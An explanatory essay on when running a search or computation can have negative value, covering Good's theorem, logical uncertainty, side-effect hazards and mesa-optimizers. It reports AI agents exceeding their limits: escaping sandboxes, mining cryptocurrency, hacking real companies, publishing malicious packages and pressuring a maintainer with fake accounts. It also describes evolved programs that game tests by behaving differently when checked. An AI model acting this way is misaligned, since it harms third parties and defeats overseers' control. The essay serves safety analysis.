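# Hazards created by running a search, and whether more computation can have negative expected value

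## Why free information should never hurt, and how computation supplies information

In decision theory, the value of a computation is the expected utility of running it and then acting, minus the expected utility of acting without it. (Expected utility is the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one.) The value of an ordinary calculation depends on how much it improves the decision and how much time and electricity it uses. Researchers in decision theory and in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning agents, have asked whether some computations could have negative value even if they used no time or electricity. They worry mostly about searches, which generate or examine many candidates, such as plans, programs, proofs or hypotheses, and return one or more that score well. A search might return a program with aims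 of its own, simulate a person in enough detail to make that person suffer, fall under the influence of an agent it simulates, or teach its user something that a rival can exploit.

The idea that more computation can do harm runs against a strong intuition. If extra thinking is free and an agent facing a choice may ignore the result, the thinking should not leave the agent worse off. The agent can use the result if it is useful and otherwise do what it would have done anyway. For observations, such as checking the forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella, a short proof supports this reasoning. A free computation that does harm must violate one of the proof's conditions.

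### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967, in a three-page note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about betting on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse's victory has one probability given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and much else about the race. On the theory Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that a bettor who takes in free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who does not.

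*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's argument to the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed in 1931 that a bettor facing a series of gambles can expect to gain at least as much with more information as with less. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages, which lay unpublished in Cambridge. Leonard Savage also proved it before Good did, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out the decision theory Good used.

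The set-up is as follows. An agent must choose one of several acts A₁, A₂ and so on. It can choose now, or it can first make a free observation and choose afterwards. The possible results of the observation, E₁, E₂ and so on, exclude one another and cover every case. Write P(Eₖ) for the probability that the agent now gives to the result Eₖ, and EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the expected utility of act Aⱼ in the light of that result. An agent that chooses now has to settle on one act for all the results together, so the best it can expect is

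maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result separately. Before looking, it can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) describes the upper line as the maximum of an average and the lower line as the average of the maxima. The average of the maxima cannot be smaller, because an agent who sees the result can always ignore it and take the act that was best without it. The best act given each result is therefore at least as good as that one, and averaging over the results preserves the inequality. The two quantities are equal only if a single act is best whatever the result, in which case the observation has no bearing on the decision.

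Suppose act A yields 10 if a certain large number is prime and 0 if it is not, while act B yields 6 either way. The agent's credence (its degree of belief) that the number is prime is one half. Without the test, it expects 5 from A and 6 from B, so it chooses B. If it can run a reliable primality test first, it expects an even chance of the result "prime", in which case it will choose A and get 10, and an even chance of "not prime", in which case it will choose B and get 6. Its expected value is then 8, so the test is worth 2.

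A less accurate test is worth less, but its value is never negative. If the test is right 80% of the time, a verdict of "prime" makes A worth 8, a verdict of "not prime" means B is the better choice, at 6, and the average is 7. If the test is right 60% of the time, a verdict of "prime" makes A worth only 6, the same as B, so the test is worth 0. If the test is less accurate than that but still better than a coin flip, the agent takes B whatever the verdict.

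Good's guarantee concerns expected value, so true evidence can still mislead. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, shows this with an example about the weather. Someone thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain, which averages 7, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, but it turns out to be windy. They get 6, when they would have got 8 without the evidence. The chance to learn was still worth having, because beforehand a gain of 6 from sun was as likely as a loss of 2 from wind. Pettigrew also credits Hosiasson with the more general result that a finer-grained observation is always worth at least as much, in expectation, as a coarser one.

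### What the proof takes for granted

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms went through the proof's hidden assumptions. One is that gathering the evidence does not change what any act is worth in any state of the world. He illustrated it with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. Asked for the last time whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. His test gave him the right answer but used up the match.

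Free information can also do harm without causing physical damage. In a case that Schwarz adapts from the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense is offered a free plot summary that names the villain. After reading the summary, the reader would choose the biography and have a less enjoyable evening than the unspoiled novel would have given, so it is rational to refuse the summary. Being allowed to ignore the information does not help, because the reader cannot choose to forget it.

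A related condition is that the state of the world does not depend on whether the agent looks or on which act it then chooses. Savage's theory assumes this independence by using the same probabilities over states for every act. The usual examples that violate it are decision problems in which somebody has predicted the agent's behaviour and prepared the situation accordingly.

The agent must also update by conditioning, so that its new credence in any claim equals its old credence in that claim given the evidence, and it must expect to update that way. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. If this prisoner takes the free test before making the choice about the prime number, he will take B and get 6 if the number is prime, because he will believe that it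 is not, and he will take A and get 0 if it is not prime. The test therefore lowers his expected payoff from 6 to 3. After updating, the agent must also choose the act with the highest expected utility, and must expect to do so. Skyrms's compulsive loser, who updates correctly but then picks the worst option, would also do well to avoid evidence.

The possible results must also be true whenever they come up, and must not overlap. In Pettigrew's example, a ball is red, yellow or blue with equal probability. If it is red or yellow, the agent will learn "red or yellow"; if it is blue, the agent will learn "yellow or blue". A bet costs 4 and pays 10 if the ball is yellow. Its expected value is initially minus two thirds, so the agent declines. But whichever message arrives, an agent that conditions on it will give yellow a probability of one half, value the bet at plus 1, and accept. The agent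 can therefore foresee that learning will certainly lead it to accept a bet it now considers bad. Both messages are true whenever they arrive, but the problem occurs because they both include yellow.

Good's theorem fails in a different way for agents with imprecise credences, whose opinions are better represented by a range of probabilities than by a single number. Bradley and Steele (2016) showed in *Can free evidence be bad?* that this happens under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. They favour theories that may permit an agent to refuse free evidence but never require it.

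### An agent with nothing left to calculate

The prime number example was inconsistent with Savage's theory, because it gave the agent a credence of one half that a particular number is prime. Primality is a matter of mathematics, and the agent in Savage's theory has no doubts about mathematics. The laws of probability assign probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every logical falsehood, however long the proof, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. The ideal agent's credence is therefore already 1 or 0, and the test has only one possible result. The sum then has a single term, so the maximum of the average equals the average of the maxima, and the test, like every other calculation, is worth zero. As it stands, Good's theorem doesn't show that free thinking is harmless, because it applies to an agent that has already finished all its thinking.

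Savage illustrated the difficulty in 1967 with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) quotes Savage's suspicion that any attempt to allow for the cost of thinking would end in paradox, though Savage admitted he could not demonstrate this.

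The demand for logical omniscience is hard to drop because the standard arguments for obeying the laws of probability seem to support it. One of these arguments is that people who break the laws will accept bets that are sure to lose. Someone with credence one half that 91 is prime will pay nearly 5 for a ticket worth 10 if 91 is prime. Since 91 is 7 times 13, the ticket pays in no logically possible world, and accepting a guaranteed loss looks irrational.

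Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same journal issue, and *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) builds on Hacking's idea. The loss is guaranteed relative to the worlds that logic allows. A person who has not yet tried dividing 91 by 7 cannot see this, because a world in which 91 is prime is still open to them. Hacking called a world personally possible if the person has not yet ruled it out by experience or reasoning. On this view, a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every personally possible world, which is a much weaker demand. A first-year student filling in a truth table can start out unsure of a formula and become surer with every row without doing anything wrong. The student's doubt is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that mathematics settles but that nobody in the student's position has worked out.

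Calculation now eliminates worlds just as observation does. Seeing rain through the window eliminates the worlds in which it is dry, and dividing 91 by 7 eliminates the worlds in which 91 is prime. Pettigrew uses this parallel to answer the complaint that Hacking's view is too lenient on lazy thinkers. If a piece of reasoning would raise the expected utility of the later decision by more than the utility lost in doing it, skipping it is irrational. In the prime-number example, the test raises expected utility by 2, so an agent makes a mistake by refusing it if the utility lost is 1, but not if it is 3.

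Another objection is that this still requires a kind of omniscience. The agent must be certain of anything that holds in all its personally possible worlds, but it might not notice that something does. Pettigrew answers that a world is ruled out only through the agent's own cognitive work, so this cannot happen without the agent noticing. That answer is a little quick, since people easily lose track of what they have worked out. Still, this demand is far weaker than requiring certainty about every digit of pi.

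### Thinking as an experiment

Good called credences that change through thinking alone "dynamic probabilities". Skyrms extended the theorem to them, and his version doesn't require the agent to list what it might learn. The agent only has to meet a requirement that Skyrms calls condition M. For example, if the agent supposes that its credence in some claim will be 0.9 after thinking, then its current credence in the claim, on that supposition, must also be 0.9. An agent that satisfies M regards the coming change of mind as learning.

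It follows from M that the agent's present credence is the average of the credences it might end up with. In the prime-number example, if p is the credence that the number is prime, the best available act is worth 6 or 10p, whichever is larger. A graph of this value against p is flat at 6 until p reaches 0.6, then climbs in a straight line to 10. Because the graph never bends downwards, spreading the credence out around its average can raise the expected value but cannot lower it. For example, suppose a calculation will stop halfway and leave the agent with a credence of either 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely. The best act is worth 9 in the first case and 6 in the second, so the expected value is 7.5, compared with 6 for acting without calculating. The argument does not depend on what happens inside the calculation.

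The guarantee that free information never hurts depends entirely on Condition M. Skyrms's example of an agent who violates it is Ulysses sailing towards the sirens. Ulysses expects that their song may convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he now thinks the rocks would be dangerous even if he became convinced. He therefore has good reason to block his ears, even though listening is free. The same problem can arise in the prime number example. If a defective program will leave the agent 0.9 sure of "prime" whatever the number is, the agent will take A, which it currently estimates is worth 5. Running the program therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff by 1, and the agent can know this beforehand.

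Deliberation also has to end. If more free thinking is always available and the decision can always wait, an agent that accepts every offer to think further will never act, even though the theorem seems to justify accepting each offer on its own. Skyrms concludes that one has to assess a policy of deliberation as a whole and count the chance of never reaching a decision against it.

### Putting a price on a program

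Computer scientists have turned the same idea into models in which the agent chooses what to run. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) begins with a puzzle about a safe. The safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth a million dollars. The safe's combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Many people would pay to learn the first 20 digits, which would cut the number of combinations to try from 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) to 2²⁰ (about a million). Yet the usual calculation values those digits at nothing, because they don't change the agent's probabilities for the secret number.

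Halpern and Pass resolve the puzzle by letting the agent choose among programs rather than acts, as in the standard theory. Each program has an output and a complexity, which can stand for running time, memory or the difficulty of finding the program. The agent's utility can depend on both, and the agent may be unsure of either. In the safe example, suppose there is time for 2²⁰ attempts. Without the hint, the best program has one chance in 2²⁰ of opening the safe, so its expected return is about 95 cents. With the hint, the best program is certain to succeed and returns the full million. The value of computational information is the expected utility of the best program once the agent has the information, averaged over what the information might turn out to be, minus the expected utility of the best program without it. The same subtraction underlies Good's theorem, with acts in place of programs.

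The subtraction makes sense only if the model includes states of the world that are mathematically impossible. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain why with another question about primes. An agent asked whether a particular number is prime can choose between two very short programs, one that prints "prime" and one that prints "not prime". One of them gives the right answer immediately, but the agent doesn't know which. The only way to represent its ignorance is to have it assign some probability to a state in which a composite number is prime. Such states are Hacking's personally possible worlds, in a form that can be used in calculations.

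An agent can benefit from learning facts about an algorithm, and how much those facts are worth depends on what the agent could do without them. Halpern and Pass consider an agent that may answer "prime", "not prime" or "pass", with a small safe payoff for passing. If primes and composites are equally likely, an agent without a good test can do little better than pass, so a fast, reliable algorithm is worth nearly the whole prize for a correct answer. If the number is drawn at random from all those below 2⁴⁰, most candidates are composite, so a program that always prints "not prime" already does well and the better algorithm adds almost nothing.

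An agent can also use metareasoning, or reasoning about its own reasoning, to decide as it goes along which computation to run next and when to stop. In the early 1990s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built game-playing programs that estimated how much each possible further step of look-ahead was likely to improve the choice of move. Icard reports that their method was thirteen times as efficient in the board game Othello as alpha-beta search, the standard technique for exploring a tree of moves. Programs of this kind base their estimates on experience with similar positions. These estimates are good enough to save time, but they routinely violate the averaging rule that condition M implies, so Good's theorem does not strictly cover the agents that use them.

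Icard ran his own simulation on 100,000 randomly generated decisions. Before choosing, agents could draw random samples from a model of their situation, but each sample reduced their payoff. Among agents that always drew the same number, those drawing two or three did best, with an average payoff of 67.4. An agent that drew one averaged 65.6, and an agent that drew nine averaged 61.1. A metareasoning agent, which used a crude rule to draw more samples when the deduction per sample was small and fewer when it was large, averaged 68.5, even though Icard deducted the equivalent of an extra sample for consulting the rule. In these runs, additional thinking eventually made agents worse off, but only because of the deduction for each sample.

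Savage's fear of a regress remains. If thinking requires a decision, then so does thinking about how long to think, and so on without end. Hacking advised ignoring the time and effort spent on the topmost decision, as scientists do when they spend ten minutes with a pencil working out whether to start a computation that will run for hours. Icard points out that nothing guarantees that the topmost decision will take little effort. He suggests that an agent could run a simple check at each stage that takes almost no effort and has only two outcomes, "think" and "act". This makes the regress manageable in practice, but it means giving up the claim that the agent optimises at every level.

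In all these models, a program takes some time and delivers an answer. If they count no loss for that time, Good's inequality holds again, and no computation in them can have negative value. But the theorem has other conditions. Running the program must leave every payoff unchanged, the facts that matter to the decision must be independent of its running, and the agent must have reason to trust the credences it will end up with. A running program is also an event in the world, so whether these conditions hold depends on which program it is. They plausibly hold for a primality test on a desktop machine. The models simply assume that they hold, so they can't show whether they do for a search through a vast space of other programs, some of which may themselves reason and plan.

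## What counts as a side effect of a computation

A running program produces an answer, and it also heats the room, writes to a disk and perhaps sends messages over a network. To value the answer separately from the rest, imagine that somebody hands the agent the same answer as a gift, so that the program never runs. Let I be the value of the gift: the expected utility of receiving the answer and then acting, minus the expected utility of acting without it. Let S be the value of everything else that running the program does: the expected utility of running it and then acting, minus the expected utility of receiving the gift and then acting. In the sum of the two, the gift cancels out, so the value of the computation is

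V = I + S.

If Good's conditions hold for the gift, I is at least zero. V can then be negative only if S is below −I, meaning the expected harm from the side effects exceeds the expected benefit of the answer. In the prime number example, a reliable test was worth 2. Suppose the program has a one-in-ten chance of wiping a disk whose contents are worth 15 to the agent. Then S is −1.5 and V is 0.5, so the agent should still run it. If the contents are worth 30, S is −3 and V is −1, so the agent should not run it, even though its answer would be free and correct.

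The equation holds however one describes the gift, but the guarantee that I is not negative requires the gift to be a true report of what the program printed, delivered in private so that nobody else changes their behaviour because of it. A program that prints "prime" may be wrong, but the report that it printed "prime" is still true, and an agent with a sensible opinion of the program's reliability can learn from it. Good's theorem applies under this description, and S includes any losses that arise because the agent trusts the program too much or has rivals watching it. Someone could instead count those losses under I and let I be negative, and the total would be the same.

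All these utilities are the agent's own, so damage to strangers counts in S only to the extent that the agent cares about them or expects to bear the consequences.

### Three tests

A process hazard is any harm that remains if the program runs to the end and the agent deletes the answer unread. For example, if the program wipes a disk, the disk stays wiped. If a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person can suffer, deleting the simulation's final report does not undo the suffering. Reading the answer carefully cannot protect against this kind of harm, so the agent has to prevent it before or during the run.

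Harm is an output hazard if it disappears when the agent reads the answer but treats it only as evidence from a possibly hostile source. In the prime number example, suppose the program is equally likely to be honest or hostile, and a hostile program always states the opposite of the truth. An agent that trusts the program completely takes act A when it prints "prime" and is right half the time, for an average of 5. When it prints "not prime", the agent takes B and gets 6. Its overall average is 5.5, which is worse than the 6 it would get without running the program. An agent that allows for hostility learns nothing from the verdict, so it takes B either way and gets 6.

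Treating the answer only as evidence works less well when the answer is a plan or a program, because someone who asks for a program usually wants to run it. If the search has returned an inner optimizer, a program that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, the user can avoid the danger by not running it, but then gets little benefit from it.

The remaining test replaces the program with a harmless oracle that supplies the same true answer. Nothing runs and nobody is trying to mislead the agent, so any harm that remains is a knowledge hazard. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives an example in which state A threatens to start a crisis that might escalate into nuclear war. The threat works partly because A does not know whether it would launch. Suppose A then works out what it would do, and state B knows that A has an answer but not what it is. B can reason that A would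 be less likely to threaten a crisis if A knew that the crisis would end in a launch. B therefore takes the threat as evidence that A knows it would hold back, and is less likely to give in. Knowing the answer leaves A worse off, even though the answer is true and secret.

B's belief causes the harm here, since A would be in the same trouble if it had never done the calculation but B thought it had. The second part of the test is therefore to check whether the harm remains when others merely expect the agent to know. If B will assume that A has done the calculation whatever A does, A suffers the harm either way, so the harm cancels out when we compare running the computation with not running it, and A might as well have the answer. This harm can make the computation's value negative only if running it changes what B expects.

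Using the tests together is safest. If B believes that A read the answer, deleting it unread does not help A, so the deletion test alone would misclassify this case as a process hazard. The oracle test corrects the mistake, because the harm occurs even when no program has run.

### Costs, mistakes and dangerous knowledge

Taken literally, S also includes the time and electricity that a program uses. The models of Halpern, Pass and Icard already include a penalty for using them. The side effects at issue are those that would remain if the agent placed no value on time or electricity.

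Some stories about evolved programs illustrate the difference. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, circuits or simulated creatures by copying candidates, varying them at random and keeping the ones that score best. Several accounts concern GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one project, the scoring also limited how much processor time a candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept for ever, since sleeping uses no processor time. These programs did nothing else, so the only loss was the time spent running them.

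A search can also return a wrong answer. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. Someone who installed this repair would regret it, but the search had changed nothing except its own answer. For a user who knows how often such repairs fail, these errors lower I towards zero but not below it, just as an inaccurate primality test does.

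Proper caution therefore prevents losses from ordinary error, as it does with output hazards, but it is easier to exercise with ordinary error. When mistakes are unrelated to the user's interests, past accuracy is a good guide to whether the next answer is right. It is a less reliable guide with a hostile source, which can answer correctly until a wrong answer would do the most damage.

The line is not sharp, because selection can produce behavior that looks hostile without a hostile agent. In another of the stories, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He measured each mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs, so they passed the test and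 then replicated quickly outside it. Passing was almost no evidence of how an organism would behave elsewhere. An agent that asks whether an answer comes from a hostile source should therefore count as hostile any source that behaves differently when somebody is checking.

Searches are also prone to a predictable error that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The candidate with the highest estimated value is usually one whose estimate was too high. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate contains an independent error of the same spread. The candidate with the highest estimate out of 10 will have, on average, an estimated value of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, those averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search therefore roughly doubles both the overestimate and the value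 the agent gets.

The larger search can still hurt an agent that takes the estimates at face value. If a safe alternative is worth 3, this agent will usually keep it after the small search, but after the large one will give it up for something worth about 2.3. In this example, the correct adjustment under the laws of probability is to halve every estimate. An agent that does so will give up the safe alternative only when the halved estimate is above 3, and it can never expect to lose by searching more. The curse comes from misreading the results, and correct statistics remove it.

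Bostrom defines an "information hazard" as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The definition excludes process hazards, which can cause harm without any information reaching anyone, and Bostrom expressly sets aside harm from false information. His definition covers information from any source, whether a computation, a laboratory or a library.

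The two ideas overlap where knowledge harms the person who has it. Bostrom calls one such risk a commitment hazard, in which learning something can weaken a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. A driver in a game of chicken, where the first to swerve loses, can win by wearing a blindfold, because the other driver then knows not to expect a last-moment swerve. Another risk is the "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target. Bostrom mentions two doctors who declined to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife and later received death sentences in a supposedly unrelated trial.

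A pathogen's genetic sequence also passes the oracle test, since it is just as dangerous when an oracle supplies it to somebody who will leak it. Bostrom says that even thinking about a risk may do harm, because a person who has a good idea will be tempted to share it. Keeping the content secret prevents the harm in such cases, but it does not help state A, whose rival only needs to know that A has done the calculation.

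### Searches that changed things outside themselves

GenProg also produced a true side effect. In one set of experiments, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched the ideal output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring function, with nothing left to compare, gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. Discarding the winning program unread would not have restored the files, so this was a process hazard, though a tiny one.

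The boundary was clearly at fault, because the candidates could delete the files that the scoring relied on. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviours eventually solved GenProg's problems. But the gap had been there from the first generation, and it did no harm until the search produced a candidate that exploited it. A larger search is more likely to produce such a candidate. If one candidate in 10,000 does damage through some gap, a search of 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of causing damage, and a search of 100,000 is almost certain to cause it.

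A boundary can also fail to prevent damage that passes through a channel the candidate is supposed to have. In 1997 a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. For those programs the move was an output hazard, and they could have avoided the crash by rejecting such a distant move.

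A computation's surroundings can also affect it. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady frequency, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. A computer generated circuit designs, set the switches to build each one and measured the result. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency of 25 kHz. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks printed on the board as an aerial. The signals stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds that the measurement took. Some of the genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

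None of this did any harm, so S was roughly zero. Anyone who installed the "oscillator" in a room without computers would have found that it didn't work, which is an ordinary error. But the search used radio, which the experimenters had not counted among the circuit's inputs. Bird and Layzell argue that this is practically impossible in simulation, where a circuit can respond only to influences the programmer has modelled. By the same reasoning, a search confined to a simulator has far fewer ways to affect its surroundings than one that builds real devices or can use a network.

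Many searches now have such access. Reinforcement learning is a search over behaviours, in which a model tries many courses of action and training strengthens those that score well. Some of these behaviours take place on real computers. ROME, a language model for programming tasks, was trained this way inside sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running code. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how the cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring, and their timestamps matched training episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code. The model had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address and used some of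 the processors for mining. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

The mining was a process hazard, since deleting the trained model would not have undone its effects. It was not simply a running cost, because the processor time it used did not go into computing anything the developers wanted, and it also exposed them to legal trouble. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects", which suggests that they served a further purpose. The matched records are good evidence that the model's own actions produced the traffic, but not of what the actions were for. The boundary also failed, because traffic got out even though the sandbox software should have restricted network access.

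Investigators have examined several cases from 2026 in much more detail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven test runs in which the company's Claude models entered real systems. The tests were meant to measure the models' hacking skills, and each run gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to reach a real security vendor's database. In four runs of another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and the damage included deleted records. Two other models each broke into third-party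 systems in a single run, and one of them stopped when it realised the systems were real.

Anthropic found all this afterward, by scanning records of the tests. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident among them in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

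In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with edited evidence about whether its surroundings were real. Clearer signs that they were real made little difference to its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, which is compatible with these results because the harm required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it.

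In a similar exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than through a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. Because no barrier had failed, these actions count more heavily against the model, though AISI also says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

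An estimate of S depends heavily on the boundary. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of roughly 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. If that were the rate for every test, testing as a whole would have negative value only if an average incident did more than 23,500 times as much harm as an average run does good. But many of those runs may never have had a working connection. In the AISI exercise, where every run had one, about one in five went beyond its limits.

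The incident most clearly relevant to the amount of computation happened at OpenAI in July 2026, also during tests of hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, exchanged messages through a shared internal service and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI staff found the agents' activity after a security alert on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

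Most of the agents responsible used a very large amount of reasoning, and as they used more, some turned to riskier strategies. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer that the scoring required, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". For these agents, the extra computation had an I of about zero and an S well below zero.

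That is a judgement made in hindsight. Beforehand, more reasoning had some chance of solving a task honestly, and an expected value has to include that chance. Very hard tasks may also have caused both the long reasoning and the risky behaviour, so the figures do not show how much the reasoning itself contributed.

In every harmful case here, something inside the search could delete files, send a move to an opponent or use a network, and a search without any such channel could not have done the same damage. A sceptic could therefore object that these AI models were acting in the world, and that nobody needs decision theory to learn that actions have consequences. The objection has some force, but the people who ran these searches wanted only a repaired program, a trained model or a measurement of skill, and most of them believed that the candidates could not reach anything important. Better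 isolation would have brought S close to zero in nearly all these cases. It would not help a person suffering inside a simulation, because that harm can occur entirely within the isolated system. Isolation also cannot be complete, because a useful search has to output its answer.

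## Searches that select a hostile optimizer

If the candidates in a search are programs, the search may return one that pursues its own aim. This is an output hazard, and it can occur even if every candidate behaved harmlessly during the search.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* explains the idea through natural selection, which shaped DNA only to copy itself and in one case produced brains. At first the brains pursued goals that went along with reproduction. Then people began to share knowledge, their circumstances changed fast, and those goals no longer matched reproduction. The article uses "daemon" for an optimizer that grows out of another optimization process. The LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same name says the article probably dates from 2016 and credits Wei Dai with a similar idea in a thread on the SL4 mailing list.

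### What counts as an inner optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the exact definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They replaced "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer" because the older word made people think of humans. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a neural network's parameters for ones that score well. If the network it finds also runs such a search, the network is an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

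The inner optimizer's objective is whatever happened to produce high scores during the outer search, and nobody writes it down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in these mazes, so training cannot separate them. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective will navigate skilfully to the furniture instead of the door.

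That agent is mistaken from its designer's point of view, but it isn't hiding anything. The argument for a hostile winner depends on two further claims, that a large enough search over programs will find some that pursue objectives, and that some of these will score well because a high score serves their objective, whatever it is. The outer search selects only on scores, so on this argument it cannot distinguish these programs from honest candidates. Eventually it returns one, and somebody acts on the output. *Open question*, an informal post about the smallest circuits that solve a problem, describes the case of prediction, where a program may predict well only because it has worked out that good predictors survive, and may stop once that is no longer true.

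### Why a search might favour optimizers

A search could in principle contain inner optimizers and never return one. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect otherwise, and the simpler is that varied tasks reward working things out on the spot. Suppose training has 1,000 units of effort to spend, and building a network that can do x units of optimizing for itself uses up 10x of them. The rest goes into tuning the network's habits, spread over N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Each situation then benefits from

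(1,000 − 10x)/N + x.

Pure tuning (x = 0) gives each kind of situation 200 when there are five kinds, but only 10 when there are 100. Putting everything into the network's own search (x = 100) gives each kind 100 in both cases. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model with questionable assumptions, and these figures only illustrate it.

Their other reason is compression. A method for solving any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long one. An outer search that prefers short programs may therefore return the general method even if it tested candidates on only one maze.

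*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) replies that the usual way of training neural networks doesn't favour search. Human programmers like short programs, and the shortest program for a task is often a crude search. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, must be close to the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of a computation of fixed size, perhaps 50 steps in sequence. If the network uses some of those steps to compare options, it has fewer left for applying better heuristics, so training is more likely to produce a loose collection of rules of thumb. On this view, evolution is a poor guide because it has to pass everything through a small genome, a bottleneck that modern networks don't have. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised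 mazes, where there may be no shortcut that beats searching.

John Wentworth answered that good general-purpose heuristics let search use much less computation than this. He also used "search" more broadly, to mean any method that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a solution. A person who solves a hard problem by analogy, considering perhaps a few dozen possibilities, is searching in Wentworth's sense but hardly searching at all in the essay's. The broad sense seems to be the relevant one for the hazard, because a program that reliably finds ways to reach a bad objective is dangerous however many candidates it considers. But the compression argument was about explicit search with a simple objective, and the essay does weaken that argument.

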